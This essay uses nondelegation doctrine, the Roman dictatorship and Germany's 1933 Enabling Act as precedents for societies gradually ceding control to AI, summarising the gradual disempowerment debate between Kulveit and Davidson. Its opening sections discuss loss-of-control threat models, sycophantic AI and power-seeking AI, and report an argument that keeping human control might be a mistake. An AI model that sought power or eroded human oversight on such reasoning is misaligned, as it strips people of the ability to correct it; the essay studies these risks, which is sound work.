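# Nondelegation Doctrines, Enabling Acts and Emergency Powers as Precedents for Ceding Control to AI

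## What it means for an authority to give its power away

Nondelegation doctrines, enabling acts and emergency powers are legal devices that transfer public power or prevent its transfer. A nondelegation doctrine limits how far a lawmaking body may hand its power to someone else; in the United States, it is the constitutional rule that Congress may not transfer its legislative power. An enabling act is a statute by which a legislature lets another body, usually the government, make rules that would otherwise need their own statute. Emergency powers let an official do in a crisis what the law forbids at other times. All of these devices exist because lawful authorities have often given power away willingly, and some never got it back.

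AI safety researchers have recently run into the same problem. Much of their field is about making AI systems do what people want, but a system that did exactly that would not stop people from wanting to hand over their decisions. If a ministry asks a perfectly obedient system to take over its rulings on welfare benefits, the system does so, and any harm comes from the ministry's request.

### Delegation, abdication and intent alignment

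A principal is the person or body that gives a power, and a recipient is the person, body or system that receives it. Delegation means that the principal lets the recipient use a power but keeps the right and the practical ability to take it back. Abdication means that the principal willingly gives a power away and can no longer direct its use or recover it.

A retired shopkeeper gives her nephew a power of attorney to pay her bills and manage her savings. She has delegated, because she reads the bank statements, knows roughly what a plumber costs, and can revoke the document at any time. Ten years later, she no longer opens the statements, her money is in banks she has never dealt with, and only the nephew understands her taxes. She has the same right to revoke, but using it would bring her affairs to a halt, so by the definition above she has abdicated, even though the nephew may have been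 honest throughout. She could name the day if she had signed her house over to him, but this change was too gradual for her to name one.

The nephew's honesty is the human counterpart of intent alignment, the property of an AI system that tries to do what its principal wants. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading AI companies have not yet found a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Even if they found one, principals would still be free to become dependent on an intent-aligned system, just as the nephew's honesty protected his aunt from theft but left her free to become dependent on him.

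### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known account of where such dependence could lead is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It describes how humans could lose influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without any seizure of power.

Economies, states and cultures today give people more or less what they want. The authors think this is partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, but mostly because these systems need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a firm needs workers, as well as customers with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Need also gives people a veto of sorts, because soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and even a totalitarian government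 has to staff its security service with people who might also refuse.

AI weakens the state's need for its citizens. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue comes from the profits of machines, and if machines do the policing, no officer is left to refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a partial precedent. These states live on oil money or similar income instead of their citizens' taxes, so they can listen to those citizens less. This is about the most concrete evidence in the paper, but it is limited because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

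Nobody has to intend the result, because each handover looks reasonable on its own. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to one that does not. A ministry that automates its casework gets faster, more consistent and, in the long run, cheaper decisions. A government that keeps slower humans in charge of its defences has to worry about rivals that do not. Some remedies add to the dependence: if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state when it no longer relies on them. Eventually, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

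Kulveit and colleagues are willing to grant that individual AI systems can be aligned with their designers' intentions. They argue that this is necessary but not sufficient, because society as a whole can drift away from what people want even while each system follows its instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz writes more bluntly in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even with alignment to user and developer solved, people would "voluntarily grant" AIs more and more power. Intent alignment leaves open whether the principal should have made the request, and whether the principal can still change course afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues list legal limits that might help, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.

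The main published criticism of this argument is Davidson (2025), *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power. Wages may disappear, he says, but people will still own capital and receive the income from it, and governments can tax any money AI systems earn. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

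Davidson goes further and asks whether a handover has to be bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, Davidson argues, and keeping control could be "a grave mistake" if a well-aligned and more capable system were available. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) tends toward the same view. In its framework, humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

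Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power does not always continue to produce real power. British officials still collect customs in the name of the king, but he has almost no say in setting the duties or spending the revenue, whereas his predecessors had a large say in both. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally at its head. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power through quiet drift, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This objection is historically fair, and it makes the monarchy a poor example of gradual, willing surrender. Kulveit's narrower point still holds, because a principal can keep a formal title after losing real control.

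Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising. In it, companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users, demand for AI that tells unwelcome truths disappears, and rival governments cannot verify each other's systems well enough to strike a deal. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the danger was smaller than that from AI systems that seek power or humans who use AI to stage a coup.

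Both sides expect that most people could lose influence through choices nobody forced on them. They differ mainly over whether the last few dozen people would lose it too, but their deeper disagreement is about timing. Davidson argues that a slow process leaves time to understand problems as they appear and to respond then, with better tools. That holds only if the people who gave the power away can still act when the problems appear. Parliaments have wrongly assumed they could, including the German Reichstag in 1933.

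### A delegate may not delegate

The legal rule against passing on delegated power, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate), developed in private business. In the English case of Catlin v Bell (1815), a woman had entrusted hats to a ship's master to sell in the West Indies. He found no buyers there and passed them to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The court held him responsible because she had placed her confidence in him and he had no right to hand the goods to another person. An agent could, however, pass on a task if the principal had agreed, if custom allowed it, or if the task required no real judgement.

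A legislature is much like the ship's master. Natelson, a writer on the American founding, applies the maxim to Congress because Congress holds only delegated power. The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic statement of the idea for legislatures in general in section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689): "The legislative cannot transfer the power of making laws to any other hands". Locke reasons that the people delegated to the legislature only the power to make laws, "and not to make legislators", so it cannot pass that power to others.

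Locke's argument is a strong one against an outright transfer of power. Someone who holds a thing on another's behalf cannot give it away, and a parliament that made a general its permanent lawgiver would be giving away power it holds for the people. It is much less clear whether the argument also rules out lending power. A parliament that lets a minister set fishing quotas, and can cancel them next week, still holds the power it has let the minister use.

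American scholars disagree about whether Locke's objection to transferring legislative power also applies to lending it. Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, deny that the founders of the United States saw anything wrong with delegation. On their reading, as Wurman (2021) reports it in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, Locke objected only to a legislature giving up its power for good, with no way to reclaim it. Wurman himself counts Locke as support for a nondelegation doctrine. Both sides can find support in the *Second Treatise of Government*. Section 134 denies the force of law to any edict without the sanction of the legislature that the public has chosen, which seems to allow edicts that have that sanction. Section 141 adds that the people are bound only by laws made by those whom they have chosen and authorised for the purpose, which seems to rule such edicts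 out. Locke plainly forbids the transfer of legislative power, but he says too little about lending it to settle the dispute.

England had already tried something close to a loan of power. Under Henry VIII, Parliament passed an act that gave the king's proclamations the force of statutes, and it repealed the act in 1547. *Originalism's Still Around No Matter What Adrian Vermeule Says*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, suggests that Locke probably knew of the episode. If the only test of delegation is whether the legislature could reclaim its power, this arrangement meets it, because Parliament did. But the repeal came in the year Henry died, and Parliament might not have been able to repeal the act while he lived. The definition of delegation therefore needs to include the practical ability to reclaim power as well as the legal right.

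### Why authorities cede power

Ceding power can still be sensible. The usual reasons for it are expertise, speed and credible commitment, and each is often a good one.

Expertise is the simplest reason to delegate. Legislators cannot all be chemists or actuaries, and people often do better by deferring to someone who knows more. The case for deferring to AI may be even stronger. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) worries about where handing decisions to AI will lead, but he has long argued for handing over more of them because research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. Private individuals defer for similar reasons, and this is not always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with an AI model, distinguishes deference from disempowerment.

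An authority may give power away so that urgent decisions are made in time. An assembly of several hundred people may need weeks to reach a decision that is needed the same day in an invasion or a bank run. The authority then cannot approve every step without bringing back the delay that the handover was meant to remove. It has to exercise control beforehand, by limiting what the recipient may do, or afterwards, by reviewing what was done.

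Credible commitment differs from the other reasons for giving power away because it works only if the power is hard to take back. An expert, by contrast, can be useful even if the principal can dismiss him at any time. A principal seeking credibility gives a power away because it does not trust itself, or because others do not trust it. For example, a government that promises low inflation may be tempted to break the promise before an election, and the public knows this, which is one argument for leaving interest rates to an independent central bank. A principal that cedes power for this reason is deliberately moving some way from delegation towards abdication, and has to decide how far it needs to go.

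### Five questions for any grant of power

The answers to five questions largely settle whether a statute delegates power or abdicates it, which nobody can tell from its title. The questions are the same whether the recipient is a Roman magistrate, a president or a computer program.

1. Who gave the power? Locke's point applies here: "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself".
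2. Who could set it in motion? A power that lies idle until a legislature declares an emergency is safer than one whose holder may declare the emergency himself.
3. What bounded it? The bound may be a date, a single task, a list of forbidden acts or a formula.
4. Who could take it back, and by what vote? One ordinary majority may be enough to grant a power that only a much larger one can recover.
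5. What happened when someone tested the limits? The shopkeeper could give good answers to the other questions for as long as she liked. She would learn what her power of attorney had become on the day she tried to revoke it.

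## The Roman dictatorship: six months and one task

The Roman dictatorship was an emergency office that put one man in charge of a crisis. The Romans used it for about three hundred years before any dictator turned it against the state, and political writers have long admired it as emergency power that worked. Dictators are usually said to have served for a single task and for at most six months. Good evidence supports the single task, but several historians now doubt that the six-month limit was ever a firm rule.

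### How the Romans made a dictator

The Roman Republic normally had no single head of government. Citizens elected magistrates to one-year terms, and each magistrate ran his own area largely without answering to the others. The two most senior, the consuls, commanded the armies and could veto each other. The Senate, a council of former magistrates, advised them but could not pass laws. These limits made it hard for anyone to become king, but they also slowed the response to an invasion.

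Devereaux (2022), in his history blog *Collections*, describes how the Romans appointed a dictator. The Senate first advised the consuls to name one. The consuls could ignore this advice, but Devereaux knows of only one case in which they did, in 431 BC, and the tribunes (officials who protected ordinary citizens) made them comply. If both consuls were in the city and could not agree on a name, they drew lots to decide who would choose. The winner could name anyone except himself, so a consul who wanted the office needed his colleague to name him. A citizens' assembly may then have confirmed the dictator's right to command, but there is no known case of it refusing.

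A consul could name almost anyone dictator, and in 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher abused that freedom. Just after he had mishandled a military command, the Senate told him to name a dictator, and in anger he named his own freedman (a former slave), Claudius Glicia. The appointment was valid, and Glicia's name went into the official list of magistrates, but outrage forced Glicia to resign.

Every dictator had a stated task, or *causa*, most often to fight a war. Other dictators held elections while the consuls were away with their armies, put down unrest, or hammered a ritual nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off disease. In 216 BC, after many senators had died fighting Hannibal at Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator just to enrol new ones. He refused to remove any existing senators because he did not think he had the authority.

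A dictator outranked the other magistrates, but they all stayed in office. He could not make law by himself, although he could put a proposal to an assembly. He chose a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss.

Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, held by roughly 70 men. Van den Berge counts 88 in *Roman Dictatorship*. Most of these men resigned as soon as they could. Devereaux thinks this was because a reputation for solving the crisis and then leaving office helped a Roman politician more than a few extra weeks in power.

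### Cincinnatus and Valerius

The most famous Roman dictator is Cincinnatus. The story goes that in 458 BC a neighbouring people, the Aequi, had surrounded a Roman army. Cincinnatus left his plough, took command, beat the Aequi and resigned after fifteen days. He, or perhaps a relative, became dictator in 439 BC and resigned after twenty-one days.

Cincinnatus's task had a clear end, because anyone could see that the army was safe. Manius Valerius had a harder task when he became dictator in 494 BC, because Rome was at war and the common people were in open conflict with the Senate. Valerius won the war and then urged the Senate to compromise with the people, but it refused. He could have claimed that the emergency continued, and many Romans would probably have supported him. Instead, he told the Senate that he could not settle a quarrel among citizens with a dictator's powers. He resigned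 early, and the people cheered him for it.

Neither story is reliable in its details. The main source for this period, the historian Livy, was born in 59 BC, some four centuries after Cincinnatus's first dictatorship. When Romans began to write history, nobody alive could remember a dictator leading an army. Livy had conflicting accounts even of who the first dictator was, and he wrote largely to give his readers examples of good and bad conduct. Van den Berge notes that scholars have lately become more willing to find real events in his work. Still, the stories of Cincinnatus and Valerius are safer evidence of how later Romans thought a dictator should behave than of what happened in the fifth century BC.

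### Which limits were real

Rome had no written constitution, so the limits on a dictator were mostly customs, which later writers turned into rules. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in his *Discourses on Livy* (book 1, chapter 34) that a true dictatorship had to be temporary and that the dictator could do nothing to weaken the state, such as taking authority away from the Senate or the people. Rousseau set the maximum term at six months. In the nineteenth century, the German historian Theodor Mommsen argued for a stricter limit, under which a dictator had to leave after six months or when the consul who had named him left office, whichever came first.

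Van den Berge considers this account far too tidy. The ancient writers seldom mention a six-month limit, and the legal historian Marc de Wilde found that six of the ninety-four recorded dictators stayed well beyond it. No surviving source reports any objection. De Wilde's total presumably includes Sulla and Caesar, since counts for the period before 202 BC all fall below ninety, so fewer than six of the early dictators may have overstayed. Even so, a limit that dictators could exceed without complaint was hardly strict. The Romans seem to have expected a dictator to leave as soon as he was no longer needed.

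Mark Wilson reaches a similar view in *Dictator* (2021). According to Bellomo's 2022 review, Wilson accepts that six months may have been the limit for the first dictators, but thinks the limit fell out of use once they had set the example of resigning when the task was done. He adds that Sulla would never have risked breaking a real six-month rule, because that would have invalidated all his acts as dictator. This last argument is weak, because a special law had appointed Sulla without an end date, and he had an army to deal with anyone who questioned it.

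The limit to a single task has much better support. In the 66 cases Wilson could examine on this point, he found only one dictator who tried to stay on beyond his task. This was probably Lucius Manlius, whom the Romans appointed in 363 BC to hammer in the ritual nail. He began raising troops for a war instead, but his opponents forced him to resign before he could march, and he faced prosecution the next year. Other dictators took on additional work at others' request, such as holding an election after a campaign.

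Machiavelli's second condition was less firm than he believed. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar has identified seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. If Devereaux is right that a dictator could legislate only through an assembly, citizens had to approve these laws, so the people kept their say over any constitutional changes a dictator proposed.

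The Romans do not seem to have had a regular vote for dismissing a dictator, but they could weaken one. In 217 BC, the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus was trying to wear Hannibal down by avoiding battle. Many Romans hated this strategy, and the people gave Fabius's master of the horse, Marcus Minucius, powers equal to those of Fabius. Minucius soon got into trouble at Geronium, and Fabius had to rescue him. The following year the Romans abandoned Fabius's strategy and suffered a disastrous defeat at Cannae. The episode shows that the people could take back part of a dictator's power during his term, and that they could do so at a bad time.

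### Why it held for three centuries

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), called the office "the most unique and successful constitutional emergency institution in all recorded history". Like Machiavelli, he attributed much of its success to the short term and the dictator's duty to preserve the existing order. But if the term was flexible and dictators sometimes changed the constitution, these limits alone cannot explain much of that success.

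Many recent historians credit custom with keeping dictators in check. Marianne Hartfield wrote that "Mos not lex restrained the dictator", meaning custom rather than law. De Wilde stresses *fides*, or good faith, which the Romans treated as a legal and moral duty and as a goddess with her own temple. A magistrate who broke faith could face prosecution as well as disgrace. Van den Berge, who follows de Wilde, concludes that these informal restraints probably mattered more than the formal ones.

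Devereaux thinks a dictator had no means of seizing power. The other magistrates were still in office and would have stopped cooperating, and the tribunes could obstruct him. His soldiers were citizens who voted in the assemblies, so to abolish the assemblies he would have needed the help of the people he was disenfranchising. He did not command his soldiers long enough to win their personal loyalty. Wilson also emphasises the dictator's isolation, but Bellomo thinks it is debatable whether early dictators lacked loyal armies.

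These explanations are hard to test against each other in the period when the office worked, because a dictator who respected custom and one who had no chance of keeping power would both have stepped down. The later period, when the custom had faded and a general had his own army, provides a better test.

### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC, the Romans appointed no dictator for about 120 years. Their wars had moved to Spain, Greece, Africa and Syria, and Rome did not need to name an emergency commander when an army was in danger a thousand miles away. The Senate relied instead on proconsuls, who held a consul's powers in a distant province. A proconsul had no colleague in his province to veto him, and he could keep the same army for years, which a dictator almost never could.

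The Republic had therefore replaced an emergency power that had strong safeguards with one that had far fewer, without having to repeal the old office. Lucius Cornelius Sulla held one command after another from 90 BC. In 88 BC, while he was consul, his enemies took away his next command, and he marched his army on Rome. He then fought in the East until 83 BC, returned with soldiers who had served him for more than five years, and won a civil war.

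By late 82 BC, one consul was dead and the other had fled. In such cases, the Senate customarily chose an *interrex*, an official who served for five days and whose only job was to hold elections. It chose Lucius Valerius Flaccus. Sulla, whose men were killing his opponents by the thousand, told Flaccus to skip the elections and ask the assembly to make Sulla dictator, and the assembly did so.

The law gave Sulla the task of reforming the constitution, which no earlier dictator had been given, and set no date for him to leave office. He could make laws without an assembly, appoint and expel senators, and ignore the tribunes. Devereaux regards this as a new office with an old name, and the view is reasonable because almost every restraint on earlier dictators was missing.

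By 79 BC Sulla had finished his reforms and resigned the dictatorship, although nobody could have forced him to. Wilson believes he was trying to follow the example of the early dictators. If so, custom still had some influence on him, but it had not stopped him from taking power, and it would not stop the next man who had the means to do the same.

Julius Caesar commanded a large army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC, then turned it against the Republic. In 49 BC, the praetor Marcus Aemilius Lepidus (a magistrate ranking below a consul) proposed a law to make him dictator, and Caesar held the office for eleven days while he ran the elections. Further appointments followed, including one in 46 BC for ten years. Early in 44 BC he became *dictator perpetuo*, usually translated as dictator for life. Wilson points out that *perpetuus* can also mean "without interruption", and that Caesar may have intended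 to resign and pass his powers to an heir. On either reading, only Caesar could decide when his power ended. A group of senators killed him on 15 March, within two months of the appointment.

Sulla and Caesar support Machiavelli's claim that the title of dictator did not cause the tyranny. Both men marched on Rome before becoming dictator, as Devereaux also points out. Their careers are weaker evidence on whether custom or a lack of loyal soldiers had restrained the earlier dictators, because by 82 BC the custom was over a century out of use and the soldiers followed their generals. The two restraints had probably reinforced each other. A custom of resigning quickly prevented dictators from building personal armies, and a dictator without a personal army had little choice but to respect the custom. Formal limits seem to have contributed least, which is awkward for anyone drafting a modern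 emergency constitution, because copying the six-month term would not reproduce the three centuries of habit that accompanied it.

### Separating the activator from the recipient

The easiest feature of the office to copy is the rule that a consul could not name himself dictator. The rule kept any one man from both declaring an emergency and receiving the emergency powers. A consul who named a dictator also put a superior over himself, so he had good reason not to invent a crisis. The rule did not guarantee a good choice, as Claudius Glicia's appointment showed.

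Sulla and Caesar never formally broke this rule. Flaccus proposed the law making Sulla dictator, Lepidus proposed the one for Caesar, and an assembly voted on each. But the separation was no longer a check, because neither Flaccus nor the voters could safely refuse. In 431 BC, the consuls had refused even the Senate and come to no harm. Whoever activates a power is separate from its recipient only if he can refuse the recipient, and this cannot be determined from the wording of a law.

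The early dictators also could not extend their own power. A dictator who had finished a war might go on to hold an election, but only if someone else wanted him to. When Lucius Manlius gave himself a new task, the tribunes opposed him and he resigned. This limit worked even without a fixed end date, of the kind modern legislatures write into sunset clauses, because everybody could see when a siege was over or when the new consuls had taken office. Sulla's task of reforming the constitution had no such visible end, so he could choose when to leave. The apparent delegation had become an abdication, because only his own resignation could undo it.

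After Caesar's death, Mark Antony, his former master of the horse, passed a law abolishing the dictatorship. Anyone who proposed a dictator or accepted the office could be put to death. The law was popular, and no Roman ever held the office again. Nevertheless, in 22 BC a delegation of senators begged Caesar's heir Augustus to become dictator. He refused, and by then he had found other ways to rule the empire alone.

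## The Enabling Act of 1933: a parliament votes itself out of power

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, gave Adolf Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own. The statute, usually called the Enabling Act, contained the kind of written limits that the Romans had mostly left to custom. It had an end date, protected certain institutions by name, and tied the power to the cabinet then in office. By August 1934 only the end date still had any force, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

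### Decrees and enabling acts before Hitler

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 already had an emergency clause, Article 48. It let the president take the measures necessary to restore public order, with the army if need be, and temporarily suspend seven basic rights. The chancellor or a minister also had to sign each decree, and the Reichstag could cancel it by an ordinary majority. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled the budget decrees of the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning. President Paul von Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag, as the constitution allowed, and issued new decrees before the next one could meet. In the election that followed, the Nazi Party went from 12 seats to 107.

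After that, decrees gradually replaced statutes. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 98 statutes passed by the Reichstag in 1930. In 1931 the Reichstag passed 34 statutes and the president issued 42 emergency decrees. In 1932 it passed 5 and he issued 60.

The Reichstag had also delegated its power by statute. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, lists twelve enabling acts between 1914 and 1933. The first passed unanimously at the start of the First World War. It let the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, take economic measures. Schneider notes that the Bundesrat soon used it for matters only remotely connected to the economy.

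The two best-known earlier acts date from October and December 1923, when Germany faced hyperinflation and a foreign occupation of the Ruhr. The October act let the government take any measures it thought necessary and urgent in financial, economic and social matters. It was to lapse if the government or its party composition changed. The Social Democrats left the coalition within weeks, so the act lapsed and the next chancellor had to ask the Reichstag for a new one in December. Only 24 deputies opposed the first act and only 8 the second.

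Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Four weeks later a fire destroyed the Reichstag building, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended basic rights. This Reichstag Fire Decree also let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order, and Hitler's ministers used it to put their own commissioners in charge of states such as Bavaria and Saxony. Nobody ever lifted the decree, and *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 2010), a collection of documents on the Act, calls it the real constitution of the Third Reich.

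### The five articles

The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, first proposed a text copied almost word for word from the act of December 1923, which spoke of "measures". By 20 March the draft had grown to cover full statutes, including ones that broke with the constitution. The Reichstag passed this version almost unchanged. It had five articles, which German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* gives in English:

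1. The cabinet could enact national laws, including those for the budget and for state borrowing.
2. These laws could depart from the constitution as long as they did not affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the Bundesrat's successor). The president's powers would remain as they were.
3. The chancellor would issue the laws, which would normally take effect the day after publication. The constitution's own rules for making laws did not apply to them.
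4. Treaties with foreign states no longer needed parliament's consent, even where they concerned matters of legislation.
5. The Act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the present one.

The cabinet could use this power without a declared emergency, so it also decided when to use it. The Act did not limit the subjects on which the cabinet could legislate, whereas the act of October 1923 had at least tried to. Article 2 promised to preserve the president's powers, but Article 3 removed his right to sign laws, and with it his chance to refuse. The Reichstag kept its own right to legislate, so in theory it could have repealed the Act the following week.

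### The two-thirds majority

Because the Act changed the constitution, two-thirds of all deputies had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. The Reichstag elected on 5 March had 647 members, so at least 432 had to attend. Hitler's party and its nationalist partner together held 340 seats.

The government kept all 81 Communist deputies out. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were also absent because they were under arrest or had fled. The Reichstag was meeting in an opera house, and according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis stationed members of their paramilitary forces, the SA and SS, in the chamber to intimidate the deputies who attended.

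The opposition's best legal option left was to stay away from the session. If the remaining Social Democrats and the Centre Party, which represented Catholic voters, had both done so, fewer than 432 deputies would have been present and the Reichstag could not have voted on the Act. Frick saw the danger, and at the start of the session the Reichstag changed its rules to count deputies who were absent without an excuse as present. Its president, the leading Nazi Hermann Göring, would decide which excuses were good enough. The Centre supported the change, arguing that someone else should settle whether it was constitutional. Schneider thinks the Reichstag gave up parliamentary democracy at this point, before it had even debated the Act. That seems right, because the new rule removed the only way a minority could still have stopped the vote.

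The Social Democrats had disagreed about whether to attend. Felder, one of their deputies, recalled in *Otto Wels* that some colleagues wanted to send Göring a sharp resolution and leave Berlin. Luise Schröder, another deputy, said she would go even if the Nazis tore her to pieces. Ninety-four of them attended, and their chairman, Otto Wels, gave the only speech against the Act. "Freedom and life can be taken from us, but not our honor", he said, in the translation by German History in Documents and Images. He also argued that because the election had given the government a majority, it could govern within the constitution and was therefore obliged to.

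The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. Göring calculated the required majority as if the Communists had never won their seats, but the Act also passed when counted correctly. With 538 deputies present, it needed 359 votes. Even if all 107 missing deputies had come and voted no, it would have needed only 430.

Their absence still mattered, because the Centre's 72 votes would have been enough to defeat the Act in a full house. With so many members missing, the Act would have passed with 372 votes even if the Centre had voted no, unless the smaller Bavarian People's Party had also voted against it.

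The Reichsrat met the same evening and let the Act through without debate. This step was the Act's weakest point legally, because Germany's constitutional court had ruled in October 1932 that a commissioner appointed by the national government could not cast a state's votes in the Reichsrat. Such commissioners now controlled the Prussian government's 13 votes and Saxony's 7. Schneider calculates that 23 votes could have blocked the Act, and he leaves open whether enough other votes were also improper to make it invalid.

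### The Centre Party's bargain

Hitler wanted the Centre's votes for prestige as well as to reach the required majority. On 20 March he told his cabinet that the party accepted the need for the Act and had asked only for a small committee that would be kept informed. The minutes that Morsey prints show that the party was much less comfortable with the Act. Its leader, the priest Ludwig Kaas, saw Hitler again on 22 March and said the text had surprised him, especially the loss of the president's signature and the length of the term. Hitler promised not to act against the president's will, and to leave judges, the states and church schools alone. He added that if he did not get the Act, he would declare a state emergency and carry out his measures anyway.

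The Centre's deputies met on the morning of the vote. Kaas told them a refusal would have unpleasant consequences for the party and that the government would get its way by other means, but he declined to recommend a decision. Brüning, the former chancellor, called the Act the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. He pointed out that nothing guaranteed Hitler's promises, and said he could hardly bring himself to vote for the Act.

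The party had put its demands in writing, and Hitler answered many of them in his speech to the Reichstag that afternoon, though not quite as it had hoped. The party wanted him to confirm that judges would stay independent, but he said that judges who could not be dismissed should show elasticity in their verdicts. He offered equality before the law, which the party had also demanded, only to those who stood behind the national interest and did not withhold their support from his government. In the passages that match the party's demands, he did not respond to its demand for a committee. Brüning later recalled that the party had also been waiting for a letter confirming the promises, which never arrived.

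Kaas announced the Centre's support anyway, assuming that the government would treat Hitler's declarations as guidelines for its laws. This was a poor bargain even if Hitler had meant some of what he said, because the Centre's leverage came from the chance that he would need its votes again, and the Act removed that need.

### How each limit failed

The first limit to be tested was the clause about the present cabinet. When Parliament passed the Act, most of Hitler's ministers did not belong to his party, and his partner Alfred Hugenberg held two ministries. Hugenberg left on 29 June 1933. Under the act of October 1923, the loss of a coalition partner had ended the government's powers, but lawyers now generally held that the cabinet remained the same as long as Hitler was chancellor. Schneider criticizes his own profession for helping to explain away every limit by reading the Act in the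 light of the new order instead of the old constitution.

The Act protected the Reichstag as an institution but not its members. A law of 31 March 1933 cancelled the Communists' seats, a decree of 7 July cancelled those of the Social Democrats, and a week later the government banned every party except the Nazi Party. The Reichstag continued to meet and passed seven more statutes before the end of the war. Two renewed the Act, and three others were the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, including laws that stripped Jews of their citizenship rights and forbade them to marry other Germans. The cabinet enacted 218 laws in 1933 alone, although Hitler had promised to use the Act only for vital measures.

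The Reichsrat lost its independence in much the same way once the national government controlled the states it represented. A law of 14 February 1934 then abolished it with its consent, in plain conflict with Article 2. The president's powers lasted until Hindenburg died in August 1934. The day before his death, the cabinet had made a law merging his office with Hitler's.

The Act's remaining limit was its end date. In January 1937 the Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, extended the Act for four years, and in January 1939 it moved the expiry date to 10 May 1943. On that day Hitler decreed that the government would keep its powers, and reserved the right to ask the Reichstag for confirmation later. Schneider compares this to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The Act ended only after Germany's defeat, when the Allied Control Council repealed it on 20 September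 1945, according to a Bundestag fact sheet that Brief History (2006) reprints.

Each limit depended on someone independent of the government who was willing to enforce it. The expiry date could work only if the Reichstag might refuse renewal, and the protection of the Reichsrat only if the states chose their own representatives. The courts could have objected at any stage, but the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the Supreme Court accepted the vote and that most judges saw Hitler's government as legitimate. Because the Act let the government change the constitution, the government could remove these people one after another by means that looked lawful. A sunset clause may work much better when parliament is free to refuse renewal.

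### Why the deputies agreed

In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff asks why a group would surrender its power and declare the surrender legitimate. The usual answers are that the group was forced to, that it miscalculated, or that its members had been won over to a hostile ideology or were colluding for their own advantage. Ermakoff finds them incomplete or misleading.

The documents in Morsey give some support to this view. Fear played a part, but the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre and still voted no. Miscalculation can explain only some of the votes, because many deputies knew what they were doing. One member of the Bavarian People's Party told his wife that they were signing their own death warrant, and a liberal deputy wrote that the Weimar state was now buried, yet both their parties voted yes. Collusion fits the Centre a little better, since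 it was bargaining for its schools and for Catholic civil servants, but its minutes show little sign that people expected to profit.

In Ermakoff's account, the deputies did not know what the right decision was or what consequences they would face, and each looked to the others for guidance. In such situations, some people follow colleagues who have already committed themselves. Others judge the group's mood from the few people they can talk to, or take a public statement as a sign of what everyone will do. Nobody wants to be left in a small, exposed minority, so this process, which Ermakoff calls collective alignment, can lead a group to a decision that many of its members dislike.

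The behaviour of the Centre Party fits this account well. Eugen Bolz, one of its deputies, wrote to his wife that whatever they did would be disastrous. *Das Ergebnis der Abstimmung*, a German teaching text, reports that he refused his consent in the party's trial vote and then followed the majority. Brüning also voted yes, despite what he had said that morning. The party's leader would not tell the deputies what to do, and in that situation people might be expected to follow those around them.

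Alignment explains why the Centre's deputies voted together better than it explains why they voted yes. Had Kaas and Brüning publicly refused, the same process might have produced 72 votes against. The threats and promises therefore still matter, because they helped sway an uncertain group. Ermakoff's account seems to work best as an addition to the older explanations, even if he disagrees with them.

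His second case is the vote at Vichy on 10 July 1940, after Germany had defeated France in six weeks. The members of both French chambers who could get there voted 569 to 80 to give the government of Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, full powers to draw up a new constitution, which the nation was supposed to ratify. Pétain never completed one. The day after the vote, he took over executive and legislative power and adjourned the chambers until further notice.

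*A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties*, by Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, finds that at Vichy, members from political families whose founder had defended democracy were more likely than others to oppose the act. In a VoxEU article, the same researchers conclude that democracies need members of parliament who can withstand peer pressure. The finding is consistent with Ermakoff's account, because these members had something other than their colleagues' behaviour to guide them. The evidence is indirect, though, since these families may also have passed on stronger convictions, in which case the members would have voted no whatever their colleagues did.

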